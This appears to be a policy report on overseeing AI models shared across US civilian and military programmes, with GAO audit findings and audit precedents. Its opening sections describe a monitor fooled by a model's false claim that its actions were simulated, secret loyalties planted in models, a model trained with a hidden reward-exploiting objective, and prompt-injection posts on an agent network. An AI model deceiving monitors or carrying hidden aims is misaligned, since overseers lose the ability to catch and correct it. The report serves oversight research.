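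When Anthropic tried its monitors on the earlier incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. This is worrying for coordination because a monitor might accept an agent's explanation for a diverted power cut as easily as an engineer would.

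These monitors also look for actions that are suspicious on their own, such as an attack on a server. Coordination across programmes could consist of permitted actions that look suspicious only when viewed together, and the evidence would be split between overseers who do not see one another's records.

### Hidden loyalties and AI-enabled coups

A person could supply the shared aim instead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They observe that people who seize a state have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and either can warn the public. If AI systems did the work of these soldiers and officials, a small group would no longer need their consent.

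Davidson and colleagues see three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve their institutions while advancing that person's interests. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, strategy or weapons design.

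A secret loyalty is a particular concern when many programmes use the same model. An insider with enough control over training would need to insert it only once, and every institution that installed the model would receive it. As AI systems do more to build new ones, a disloyal system might also pass the loyalty on to its successors.

The four conditions would then be easier to meet. The copies would share an aim from the start and need little communication, because each could favour the same person within its own programme. In the invented example, the supply agent might send fuel first to units whose commanders were in the plot, while the grid agent kept the power on at their bases. Permissions would still be an obstacle, since neither agent commands troops. The danger that Davidson and colleagues describe depends largely on governments giving AI systems much more control over military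 force than they have in the programmes documented so far.

They propose that developers set rules against helping anyone seize power illegitimately, train their models to follow those rules, audit them for secret loyalties, and protect the training process from insiders as well as outsiders. Developers should also share information about their systems' capabilities, and access to those capabilities, with several independent parties. Governments, they say, should make these measures a condition of purchase and build technical expertise in more than one branch of the state. Governments should also buy military AI from several providers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

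Some of these measures have drawbacks. Wider access to powerful capabilities makes a monopoly less likely but gives more people the chance to misuse them. Under a rule against illegitimate orders, someone has to decide which orders are illegitimate. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a supplier should have any say over lawful military uses. A general might also reasonably fear that a model would flag a valid order as possibly illegitimate in an emergency.

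Institutions may adopt AI too slowly for this scenario to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that adoption is slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations need time to make new systems safe and adapt to them. They were not replying to the coup report, but if they are right, governments should have years to build safeguards. The Defense Department's experience supports both sides, since GenAI.mil spread very quickly but mostly for tasks such as drafting reports, which would be of little use in a coup.

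A secret loyalty would also have to survive testing. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers. They then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not.

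This result is encouraging for auditors with full access, although it comes from one model with an objective that researchers had planted. An American agency that can only query a model is in the same position as the fourth team. Queries may be enough to find a scheduler's mistakes, but they seem a weak way to find a loyalty that someone deliberately hid.

A second supplier probably protects better against insider tampering than against wrong answers, because an insider at one company cannot directly alter another company's model. The logistics command could therefore have a second supplier's model check the supply plan, provided neither supplier had trained its model on the other's outputs.

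## Why can several overseers miss what one would see?

Several overseers can miss a problem that a single one would see, because each sees only part of the evidence and has a reason to leave a costly audit to the others. If they make separate demands of the same supplier, they can also weaken its incentive to do good work for any of them. Overlapping overseers sometimes catch one another's mistakes, but only if they examine the same thing.

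### Split signals

Suppose ten programmes use the same model, and each has its own overseer, who expects one anomaly a month, such as an agent opening a file that its task did not require. This month, each overseer sees two. If anomalies occur at random and independently, an overseer will see two or more in 26% of months, so none of the ten has cause for alarm. Together, however, they have seen 20 anomalies where they expected 10, and chance alone would produce 20 or more in about one month in 290.

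The programmes could not solve this by lowering their thresholds. If each raised an alarm at two anomalies, at least one would raise a false alarm in 95% of normal months. An overseer could keep a running count instead. After ten months at two anomalies a month, one programme would have seen 20 where it expected 10, which is the same evidence the ten programmes have together after one month. But by then the supplier might have replaced the model, and the count would have to start again.

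An overseer cannot tell from a high total alone what caused it. The cause could be a faulty update or a storm that sends unusual requests to every programme. Shared causes like these also make the total vary more in normal times. If the monthly counts of any two programmes have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the total rises from 3.2 to 5.3, and a total of 20 anomalies is less than two standard deviations above normal. An overseer would need past records from all ten programmes to know how unusual the total was. Agents that coordinated only through permitted actions might not add any anomalies to the count.

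Something close to a split signal has already occurred on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents in posts, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. An organisation whose agent read one of those posts might have noticed a single odd request to another service. Only someone who could see the whole platform would have known there were 60 copies.

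The programmes must also agree on what an anomaly is before they can add up their counts. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can use the same label, such as "authorised", to mean different things. If the laboratory recorded only blocked actions and the grid operator recorded every unusual request, their combined total would mean little.

### Free riding

Suppose an audit of a shared model costs 3 and is worth 2 to each of five institutions, or 10 in total. The audit is worth doing, but no institution will pay for it alone because it would spend 3 to gain 2. If all five split the cost, each would pay 0.6 and come out 1.4 ahead. But each would do even better by letting the other four pay, as long as it still received the results.

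*Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) gives a mathematical model of two legislative committees that oversee one government agency. The committees can see what the agency's project cost, but not how much of the cost was unavoidable. Either committee can pay for an audit that may reveal this, and the other then learns the result for free. For some audit costs, the committees audit too little, even though both want the same thing from the agency.

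In the example with five institutions, a worthwhile audit goes unbought only if it costs between 2 and 10. One institution would pay for a cheaper audit by itself, and a more expensive one would not be worth doing. A private reward can persuade an institution to pay for an audit within that range. Gailmard's committees, for example, may gain publicity from exposing waste, which they do not have to share. An institution that gained more than 1 in this way would pay for the audit that costs 3.

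Better audits can make a fault less likely to be found. Suppose two institutions share a system, finding a fault is worth 10 to each, and an audit costs 2. If an audit has a 70% chance of finding the fault, both institutions will pay for one. The second audit raises the chance that somebody finds the fault from 70% to 91%, which is worth 2.1 to the institution that pays for it. Suppose a new method then raises the success rate of each audit to 75%. A second audit would be worth only 1.9, so one institution relies on the other's audit. The chance that somebody finds the fault falls from 91% to 75%, and the two institutions are worse off overall, even after saving the cost of an audit.

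Gailmard proves that several overseers can miss what one would see, though only when audits already succeed more than half the time. Making oversight a larger part of each committee's job also widens the range of audit costs at which the committees audit too little. This suggests that a dedicated AI oversight office in every agency might not solve the problem. The problem would disappear if the committees decided as one body. The argument is mainly mathematical, but Gailmard finds suggestive support in research on the US Congress, where specialist oversight committees had less developed information networks than other committees.

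American policy may encourage free riding among agencies. OMB tells agencies to reuse one another's AI assessments, which makes each assessment more valuable but also gives an agency a reason to wait for someone else's. Classified programmes often could not share their results. That secrecy would end free riding, because the other institutions would gain nothing from an audit, but it would not produce one, because an institution that paid 3 would still gain only 2.

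Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that when American intelligence agencies have too many overseers, the overseers often neglect their duties, and the agencies can "forum shop" for the one most likely to give them the result they want. Intelligence scandals still usually lead to calls for more oversight bodies. An AI supplier might forum shop in a similar way by seeking its first security authorisation from the least demanding agency, since other agencies can then rely on it.

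### Conflicting instructions

Institutions that share a supplier may also want different things from it. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies what happens when several parties, called principals, separately try to influence one agent, a person or organisation whose actions affect their interests. Common agency is delegated when the principals each choose to give the same agent a job, and intrinsic when they have power over the agent whether or not it wants to deal with them, as when two levels of government tax the same company. An AI supplier is in both positions, because it agreed to its contracts with the laboratory, the grid operator and the logistics command but did not choose its regulators.

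In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the principals cannot watch the agent's work, so each offers its own reward for results, and the agent responds to the total. The principals together pay the least that would induce whatever the agent ends up doing, because otherwise any of them could cancel out the others' offers and substitute a cheaper total. But the agent may end up doing the wrong thing. If a united group of principals could get the best result at no extra cost despite not seeing the work, separate principals can too. If hidden work would already cause a united group losses, separate principals generally lose more.

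The economist Avinash Dixit taught a simple version of this theory in Princeton University's *Economics of Uncertainty* course. In the lecture notes, *Incentives for Effort* (2009), the agent does a separate task for each principal, and the result of each task depends partly on effort and partly on luck. The agent receives a fixed fee plus a bonus that rises with the result. If the principals act jointly, the best bonus, as a share of what a better result is worth to them, is

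1/(1 + rkv)

Here r measures how much the agent dislikes risk, k measures how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome, and v is the variance of the luck, or how widely luck makes the results vary. If luck played no part, v would be zero and the agent would receive the full value of any improvement. The more luck matters, the riskier a bonus is for the agent. The principals have to compensate the agent for that risk, so they offer a smaller bonus.

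If n principals act separately, the total bonus for each task falls to

1/(1 + nrkv)

It falls because each principal rewards success at its own task but penalises success at the others'. The penalty discourages effort on tasks the principal does not care about, and an agent with less work will accept a lower fixed fee. Let S be the total bonus for one task. The principal who benefits from the task offers 1 − rkvS, and each of the others offers −rkvS. Adding all n offers gives S = 1 − nrkvS, which rearranges to the formula.

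For example, if rkv is 1, principals who act jointly offer the agent half the value of a better result. If two principals act separately, one offers a bonus of two-thirds of that value and the other imposes a penalty of one-third, so the agent's net bonus is one-third. With ten principals, the net bonus is one-eleventh.

This theory fits the supplier much better than the model. A supplier earns money from its contracts, has a limited number of engineers, and can turn down work that pays too little, whereas a model has no income to lose and cannot decline a contract. Developers use rewards to train models, but the agencies that use a model do not ordinarily set those rewards. When a model receives conflicting instructions, its response depends on its training and on which instructions the surrounding software puts first. If the laboratory told a shared agent to publish its results and the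 command told it to disclose nothing, the formula could not predict what the agent would do.

Even for a supplier, the formula may overstate the loss. A laboratory is unlikely to fine its supplier for planning another programme's fuel deliveries well, although demanding the supplier's best engineers might have a similar effect. According to the lecture notes, if principals cannot base their rewards on one another's results, the bonus returns to 1/(1 + rkv), however many principals there are. Secrecy between programmes could therefore reduce this loss, even though it makes split signals harder to detect.

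A large company may also care little about the risk in any one contract, which makes r small. If rkv is 0.1, the bonus is 91% of the value when the principals act jointly and 77% when three of them act separately. Some economists also doubt the basic prediction. *An Experimental Examination of Common Agency* presents a model of regulators in which the agent keeps strong incentives, and tests it against the earlier theory in an experiment.

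Gailmard's model connects weak incentives with free riding. When two committees oversee an agency separately and do not know which costs are unavoidable, they get less effort from it than a single overseer would. If a successful audit identifies those costs, the committees can get as much effort as a single overseer. An audit could similarly help a supplier's customers, for instance by showing whether the errors in its insulation forecasts were avoidable. But each customer would prefer another to pay for it.

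### What overseers lose at an organisation's boundary

In a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues examine what happens when AI agents from different organisations interact. They sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules, like sellers in an online marketplace. In open environments, agents deal with unfamiliar parties on public infrastructure, and no central authority sets the rules.

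With each step, an organisation loses some control over four practices.

| | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing actions | One organisation holds all the logs | Logs stop at each boundary unless the participants join them | Nobody can require every agent to identify itself |
| Authorising agents | The organisation can withdraw any permission | No participant can reverse a deal or data transfer alone | Nobody can order a shutdown everywhere |
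| Watching agents at work | Staff can monitor every agent | Each participant sees only its own agents unless monitoring is shared | No central platform exists from which to watch |
| Testing | The organisation can test the whole system | Only joint tests cover the whole system | The other agents are unknown and keep changing |

In one of the report's hypothetical cases, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A manager could cancel the purchase if the seller were another department of the same company, but the seller is a different company, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. An open environment might have no such process, and the main defences would be to limit what the agent could do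 and to treat every stranger as untrustworthy.

Reid and colleagues use the term "population-scale monitoring gap" for when an organisation can see everything its own agents do, but not the wider pattern they may be part of. They cite an example involving older software, from a study of German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the algorithms could not message one another. One station's records would probably have shown only sensible responses to a rival's prices.

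To close the gap, Reid and colleagues propose that participants report incidents to one another and combine their data in a shared monitoring system. This system could look for agents that repeatedly act in step and pause them automatically. Each participant would also keep a cryptographically signed log of its own agents' actions for later investigations. The signature would commit the participant to the accuracy of its record, though it would not prove that the recorded actions took place.

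The invented example illustrates the monitoring gap. The grid operator could have a complete record of changes to its outage schedule, and the logistics command a complete record of fuel deliveries, without either knowing that the two were correlated. OMB's memorandum is a small step towards federated governance among American civilian agencies, but it would not give the grid operator and the command a shared set of rules, because it excludes national security systems.

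The three institutions answer to the same government, which could order them to share logs or test their agents together. Reid and colleagues' open environments lack this advantage. The institutions also have less reason to hide a problem than sellers, who profit when their agents keep prices high. Neither the grid operator nor the command gains if its agents serve an aim that nobody set, though officials might still want to avoid embarrassment.

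A larger difference is that Reid and colleagues study only interacting agents, whereas separate copies of a model can fail together without any contact. Their framework also does not fit a single persistent agent with three mandates, because its tiers are based on each agent belonging to one organisation. If three institutions governed one agent, they would have no boundary between agents at which to place a log or a check. Information from the laboratory could influence a decision for the command without leaving the agent's memory.

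### When overlapping overseers help

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication, which reformers tend to treat as waste, can make a government more reliable than any of its parts. Suppose three overseers examine the same system and each has a 20% chance of missing a certain fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Gailmard's model allows for this benefit, since both committees will audit if audits are cheap enough.

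Overseers cannot easily be independent when they rely on the same evidence. The beta-factor formula applies to them as well as to programmes. If half of each overseer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a misleading test report from the supplier, the chance that all three miss the fault is 0.1 + 0.1³, or about 10%. Institutions with different purposes may do better, because a laboratory focused mainly on accuracy and a command focused mainly on secrecy are likely to overlook different things.

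Each overseer must also keep making an effort. Gailmard cites political scientist Michael Ting's work showing that redundancy does not necessarily make a bureaucracy more reliable once its parts can leave work to one another. But three independent overseers can slacken considerably and still do better than one with a 20% chance of missing the fault, as long as each has no more than a 58% chance of missing it.

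The laboratory, the grid operator and the command can all test the model they share. If it underestimates how fast insulation decays, there are three chances to find out, provided that whoever finds the error tells the others. But none of their reviewers can see a dangerous combination of permissions that spans two programmes, so three reviewers are no better than one at catching it. A single overseer who could see all three programmes would be much more likely to catch it, even with a 20% chance of missing it.

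## What have auditors found about how governments oversee AI?

American auditors have found that the offices overseeing government AI are short of staff, keep incomplete records and often fail to share what they learn. The auditors mostly looked at individual agencies, uses and purchases of AI, and did not test whether systems in different programmes could cause harm together.

Most of the evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Defense Department oversees its own AI.

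### Responsible AI at the Pentagon

The Defense Department calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI." It adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and in May 2021 the deputy secretary set six tenets for applying them. In 2022 the department issued a plan that divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to different offices.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the department's components, such as the armed services and defence agencies, implement it. Officials described this to GAO as a federated approach. It resembles the federated governance that Reid and colleagues describe, and it depends on the components communicating with one another. The Responsible AI Working Council has been their permanent forum since May 2021.

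The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes GAO's findings at length, reports that officials from four components ran into problems during the gap that "would have benefited from collaboration". For example, Air Force officials had difficulty getting other components' practices while building their own governance structure. The AI office blamed competing priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

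The AI office is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled just three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. Its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April 2026, about four years after the plan, 29 of the 64 lines of effort (45%) were unfinished. That count gives every line equal weight, so it does not show how important the unfinished work is. One of the first lines the department completed was to appoint or hire a Responsible AI lead in each component.

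The reorganisation began in August 2025, when the deputy secretary moved the AI office under the department's head of research and engineering. The office had reported directly to the deputy secretary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the change "an effective demotion". Supporters argued that the move would bring AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster.

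They may be right, but speed and scrutiny can conflict. The Responsible AI Division, where the office's vacant posts are, is meant to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. It therefore lacks an auditor's independence from the people who build and run AI systems. The office's policy staff also use "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare uses of AI with existing defence policy to find gaps and safety problems, but the standard is still the department's own policy.

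### A survey of ten military uses of AI

Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed 10 Pentagon components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition or agentic AI. The table gives results from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

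| Answer | Components, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 |
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 |
| Did not know whether outputs would have continuous monitoring | 3 |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
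| Had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

More components had taken steps to create an oversight body than to assign it work. The three that were unsure about monitoring may still do it, because the question was about what would happen after deployment, and the person who answered may not have known the plans. But the uncertainty matters for finding patterns across programmes, because a signal split among them becomes visible only if every programme records its anomalies.

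The four components without matching requirements pose a different problem for auditors. If nobody has written down how reliable or traceable a system must be, an auditor can describe how it behaves but cannot easily say whether it passes.

According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said in a written answer that Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment, and the Air Force said in another that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If both problems persist, staff on the classified networks covered by the May 2026 agreements could lack the department's own Responsible AI tools and clear information about the model.

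GAO cautions that the survey does not support conclusions about the whole department. It covered ten uses, less than 3% of the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, and they were not a random sample. The components answered while the council was inactive or only just resuming, so they may have described oversight at a low point. They also answered before the department opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 and signed the agreements for classified networks. GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026, but the survey cannot show whether oversight has kept up with this expansion.

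The figure of 378 is probably too low, since officials told GAO that they were still collecting information and that the true number was likely to be higher. It also counts use cases rather than agents. A use case is a scenario in which the department employs AI, such as finding objects in satellite images, and it can involve many agents. By May 2026 the department had counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil alone.

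### Recommendations that remain open

GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and address its shortage of Responsible AI staff. The department agreed to both by email. GAO cannot order changes, and the department has a mixed record on earlier recommendations.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) made seven recommendations on the department's AI strategy, inventory and collaboration. The department has carried out six, but has not completed the seventh, which is to define who does what when components collaborate on AI. In 2024, officials expected to publish the necessary directive, but they postponed it after the reorganisation and now estimate completion by April 2027. The department also has not finished identifying its AI workforce, which GAO recommended separately. In October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on its earlier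 recommendations about collaboration and staffing.

The most persistent gap thus concerns work that no component can do alone. A component can appoint a Responsible AI lead on its own, but an agreement about shared responsibilities needs every party's consent, and the department has had to renegotiate this one as its structure changed.

### Lessons from buying AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 AI purchases by the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and GSA. Auditors read 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies had awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials involved.

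OMB wants agencies to use an online repository, which GSA is developing, to share what they learn about buying AI. Officials at all four agencies, including GSA, told GAO that they were not prepared to do so because their policies did not require them to collect these lessons. All four agreed to change their policies.

The lessons are practical, such as which contract terms protect an agency's rights over its data and what testing to require from a supplier. Suppose the grid operator in the invented example discovers that its contract does not require the supplier to announce changes to the model. If the operator never records this, the logistics command may sign the same contract a year later. Free riding could make such gaps worse, but GAO's simpler explanation is that nobody had told the staff to write the lessons down.

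In some cases, companies offered AI capabilities before an agency had set specific requirements for AI. This can bring useful technology into government quickly, but auditors then face the same problem as with the four military uses that had no matching requirements.

Like the Pentagon survey, the study covers too few cases to give a government-wide rate. But its main finding is about agency policies, which apply well beyond the 13 purchases.

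### Ninety-four requirements and ten groups

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 current AI requirements, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents, that apply across the federal government or affect all of it. For instance, agencies must appoint a chief AI officer, prepare an annual inventory and publish an AI strategy. However, GAO also found that, as of January 2026, OMB's government-wide guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

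GAO also counted ten executive branch groups that oversee federal AI or advise on it, including the White House science office, the National AI Advisory Committee and several interagency committees. These amount to fewer than ten independent checks, because some of the groups belong to the same hierarchy. For example, a subcommittee on machine learning and AI reports to a committee of the National Science and Technology Council and also carries out work for a separate Select Committee on AI, so those two committees are not independent of each other.

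The interagency committees mostly advise and coordinate. The machine learning subcommittee comes closest to a government-wide view, since its duties include an annual report on the status of AI applications across federal agencies. But this report covers only unclassified applications.

GAO aimed to describe the groups' duties, so its study does not establish how well the groups perform them. Officials from OMB and the White House science office also declined to meet the auditors, although the science office sent written comments.

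An inspector general is an independent office inside a US agency that audits and investigates that agency. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which supports small companies with loans and advice, concluded that the agency needed an AI governance board, a strategy for generative AI and a better way to classify high-impact uses. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that GAO and Congress had already criticised the agency over AI. Outside auditors can therefore add pressure, but these recommendations all concern one agency's internal arrangements.

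### What the AI inventories cover

The federal inventory of AI uses is the closest thing to a public overview of government AI. Agencies must list uses that are in development, on trial, in operation or recently retired, including AI inside larger software products. Each agency publishes its own list, and OMB combines them.

The rules have two large exceptions besides the exemption for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. Agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. They also leave out most basic and applied research, unless the research aims to build an application for the agency, the AI significantly influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has approved moving the AI into operations.

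OMB also lets agencies confirm that they use AI for 20 common tasks, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, without describing each case. This exemption does not cover high-impact uses. It greatly reduces paperwork, but it removes detail about the general-purpose models that agencies are most likely to share.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in the early AI inventories of 15 of the 20 civilian agencies it checked. The 20 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and two had listed uses they later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on inventories and other AI requirements, and by July 2025 the agencies had carried out only four. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) asked agencies for figures on uses they did not have to list individually,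 as well as their inventories.

OMB released the latest combined inventory, which covers 2025, in April 2026. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), it contains 3,611 uses, 445 of which agencies classified as high-impact. GovExec calculates that the total rose by 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%. The difference probably comes from the 2024 total, since GovExec's figure of 1,757 is lower than the one Brookings' percentage implies.

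Part of the growth in disclosed AI uses reflects better reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development, according to a spokeswoman cited in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The rest of the government still added about 1,000 uses.

Agencies provide much less information about risk than the totals suggest. For each deployed high-impact use, an agency must state whether it has taken the precautions OMB requires, such as testing and independent review. Brookings found that more than 85% of these uses lacked some of the required information. Agencies may have taken precautions they did not record, but an outsider cannot tell which agencies did.

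Some uses may also have escaped the stricter rules. Agencies listed 110 uses that they had decided were not high-impact, although OMB's rules presume that they are. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge, because AI often informs a person who then decides. If an engineer at the grid operator had to approve each schedule the agent proposed, the operator could call the engineer's judgement the principal basis, even if the engineer almost never disagreed with the agent.

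The inventories also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, an initiative the Trump administration launched in 2025 to cut waste and fraud across federal programmes. This omission matters for studying what happens between agencies.

### Can anyone trace one model across agencies?

Readers cannot reliably trace one model through the public inventories. OMB's form for the 2025 inventory has fields for the vendor's name and the name of any system with a security authorisation, but none for the model or its version. It also has no field for the permissions an agent holds or the other agencies' systems it connects to. Some agencies mention the model in a free-text description.

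President Trump's February 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's products prompted journalists to look for them in agencies' AI inventories. For FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, reporters searched the 2025 inventories of 20 agencies and found Claude, or Anthropic's tools more generally, in about half. They called this "almost certainly an undercount". GovExec counted 25 uses of Claude and 102 of Microsoft's Copilot in the combined inventory. Copilot is a product name, however, so an auditor would still need to find out which model each version runs.

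Such a search can miss some uses. About 100 Treasury engineers were writing code with Anthropic's products, but the department's inventory did not mention Claude. The omission may not have broken any rule, because writing code is one of the 20 uses that agencies may report collectively.

Intermediaries make it harder to trace which AI model an agency uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI that used Claude through Amazon Web Services. The department named all three, but the form allowed it to name only Andesite, in which case a search for Claude would have missed the tool. NASA gave more detail than most agencies, listing the version, Claude Sonnet 3.5, for two chatbots.

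Gaps like these make it much harder to trace a model across several agencies. If each entry had a 50% chance of naming its model, independently of the others, a search for a model shared by three agencies would find all three uses only one time in eight (0.5³). If one of the three uses were in a defence programme, the search would never find them all.

The order gave agencies up to six months to remove Claude, which could have tested whether they knew everywhere they used it. But a federal court paused the order on 26 March, and GSA (2026) restored Anthropic's models to their previous status, so civilian agencies never had to prove that they had found every use.

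Officials can see more of the government's AI use than the public can. The Defense Department keeps its own record of AI activities, although the inventory law does not require it to. The first version, which GAO reviewed in 2022, left out classified work. By the time of the purchasing study, GAO's auditors had access to a classified list of over 200 activities and used it to choose four defence cases. They chose most of the civilian cases from public inventories and news reports.

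One audit team therefore had access to records of both civilian and military AI. It used them to select purchases for study and did not try to match models across the two lists. The lists might not have allowed this, especially where a civilian agency had named only the vendor. In other work, the defence exemption has limited auditors to civilian inventories. When GAO studied generative AI at 12 agencies, for example, it could review inventories from only the 11 civilian ones.

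### Harm between programmes

None of these studies looked for harm that arises between programmes. In the Pentagon survey, each component described one use of its own. In the purchasing study, auditors compared how agencies had bought AI, but not what the resulting systems could do together. The inventory reviews checked whether agencies had filled in the required information. That these studies reported no cross-programme harm is therefore weak evidence that such harm is rare.

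The studies give some reason to doubt that anyone would notice a coordination problem across programmes. Not all of the ten military components asked could say whether anyone would monitor the outputs of systems they had chosen to develop or use. The forum where they might have compared problems went months without meeting. Civilian agencies were not systematically collecting the lessons they were supposed to share. Better staffing and records would help each institution supervise its own AI and would also give a later auditor evidence to compare.

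If GAO surveyed the three institutions in the invented example as it surveyed the Pentagon, it might find that the laboratory had no written requirements, the grid operator monitored its agent every day, and the logistics command's oversight board seldom met. It could recommend sensible fixes for all three, but it would not learn from the survey that the institutions' combined data could produce the list of vital substations.

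## Which bodies already audit one organisation on behalf of many?

Several bodies already examine one organisation, or one operation, on behalf of many institutions. An American university with grants from five federal agencies undergoes one yearly audit instead of five, and the European Union has begun to supervise the technology companies that its banks depend on. None of these bodies examines how one AI model behaves in different programmes, but their founders had to decide who may start an examination, who may see secrets and who must act on the findings. Anyone designing a cross-programme audit would have to make the same decisions.

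Five precedents are close enough to compare. The Single Audit Act of 1984 replaces many federal financial audits of a grant recipient with one. The lead inspector general arrangement brings together the inspectors general of the Defense Department, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which handled foreign aid. In 2009 five inspectors general reported together on the President's Surveillance Program, a secret programme begun after the 11 September 2001 attacks. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, lets American agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) assigns a lead overseer to each technology company that many financial firms rely on.

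| | Who starts it | What the examiner can compel | How it handles secrets | Who receives the results | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single audit | The law, once a recipient spends $1 million of federal money in a year | The recipient's accounts and records | Assumes a public report | A federal clearinghouse, the funding agencies and the public | Each funding agency, for its own grants |
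| Lead inspector general | The chair of the inspectors general's council, once an overseas operation qualifies | Agency records, though the Defense Secretary can sometimes block access | Public report, with a classified appendix if necessary | Congress, the departments and usually the public | The departments; inspectors general only recommend |
| 2009 joint review | Congress, through a one-off law | Agency records, but not interviews with former officials | Public summary and a separate classified report | Four congressional committees and agency leaders; the public got the summary | The President or Congress |
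| FedRAMP | A cloud company that wants federal customers | Evidence the company must supply to keep its authorisation | Agencies can read the security file; the public cannot | Federal agencies | FedRAMP or an agency, by withdrawing authorisation |
| DORA lead overseer | EU financial authorities, when they designate a company as critical | Documents and inspections, backed by daily fines | Staff have a duty of professional secrecy | The company and national financial supervisors | National supervisors, by telling firms to stop using the service |

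### One audit that many agencies accept

Before 1984, each federal agency that gave money to a city or a university could send its own auditors, who might check the same payroll system several times. The U.S. Code's *Audit requirements; exemptions* now requires a single yearly audit of any organisation outside the federal government that spends enough federal money under more than one programme. The threshold rose from $750,000 to $1 million for financial years starting from October 2024, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Purpose for Single Audit Submission*.

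The recipient hires an independent auditor, who checks its financial statements and its list of federal spending. For each major programme, the auditor also tests the recipient's internal controls and its compliance with the rules. If the auditor finds problems, the recipient must submit a plan to correct them or explain why no correction is needed.

Under this law, agencies must rely on the audit as far as it meets their needs. An agency can still order another audit, but must pay its full cost and avoid repeating earlier work. Agencies can also demand copies of the auditor's working papers to check the conclusions. This avoids the free riding described earlier because the audit takes place whether or not any agency volunteers to pay for it.

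A single auditor can also notice problems that separate auditors would miss. If a university charged one technician's whole salary to a health grant and again to an energy grant, each agency's records might look correct. But the auditor tests each programme against that programme's own rules, and the law does not require a performance audit unless OMB authorises one. The auditor could therefore catch the double payment without considering whether two research results, each harmless alone, were dangerous together.

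The quality of single audits has been uneven. In 2007, federal inspectors general published a review of 208 single audits and estimated that about 49% of all single audits were acceptable, more than a third were unacceptable, and the rest had limited reliability. But the acceptable audits covered about 93% of the money in the sample, because large recipients tended to have better audits. Congress has since required a government-wide analysis of audit quality every six years.

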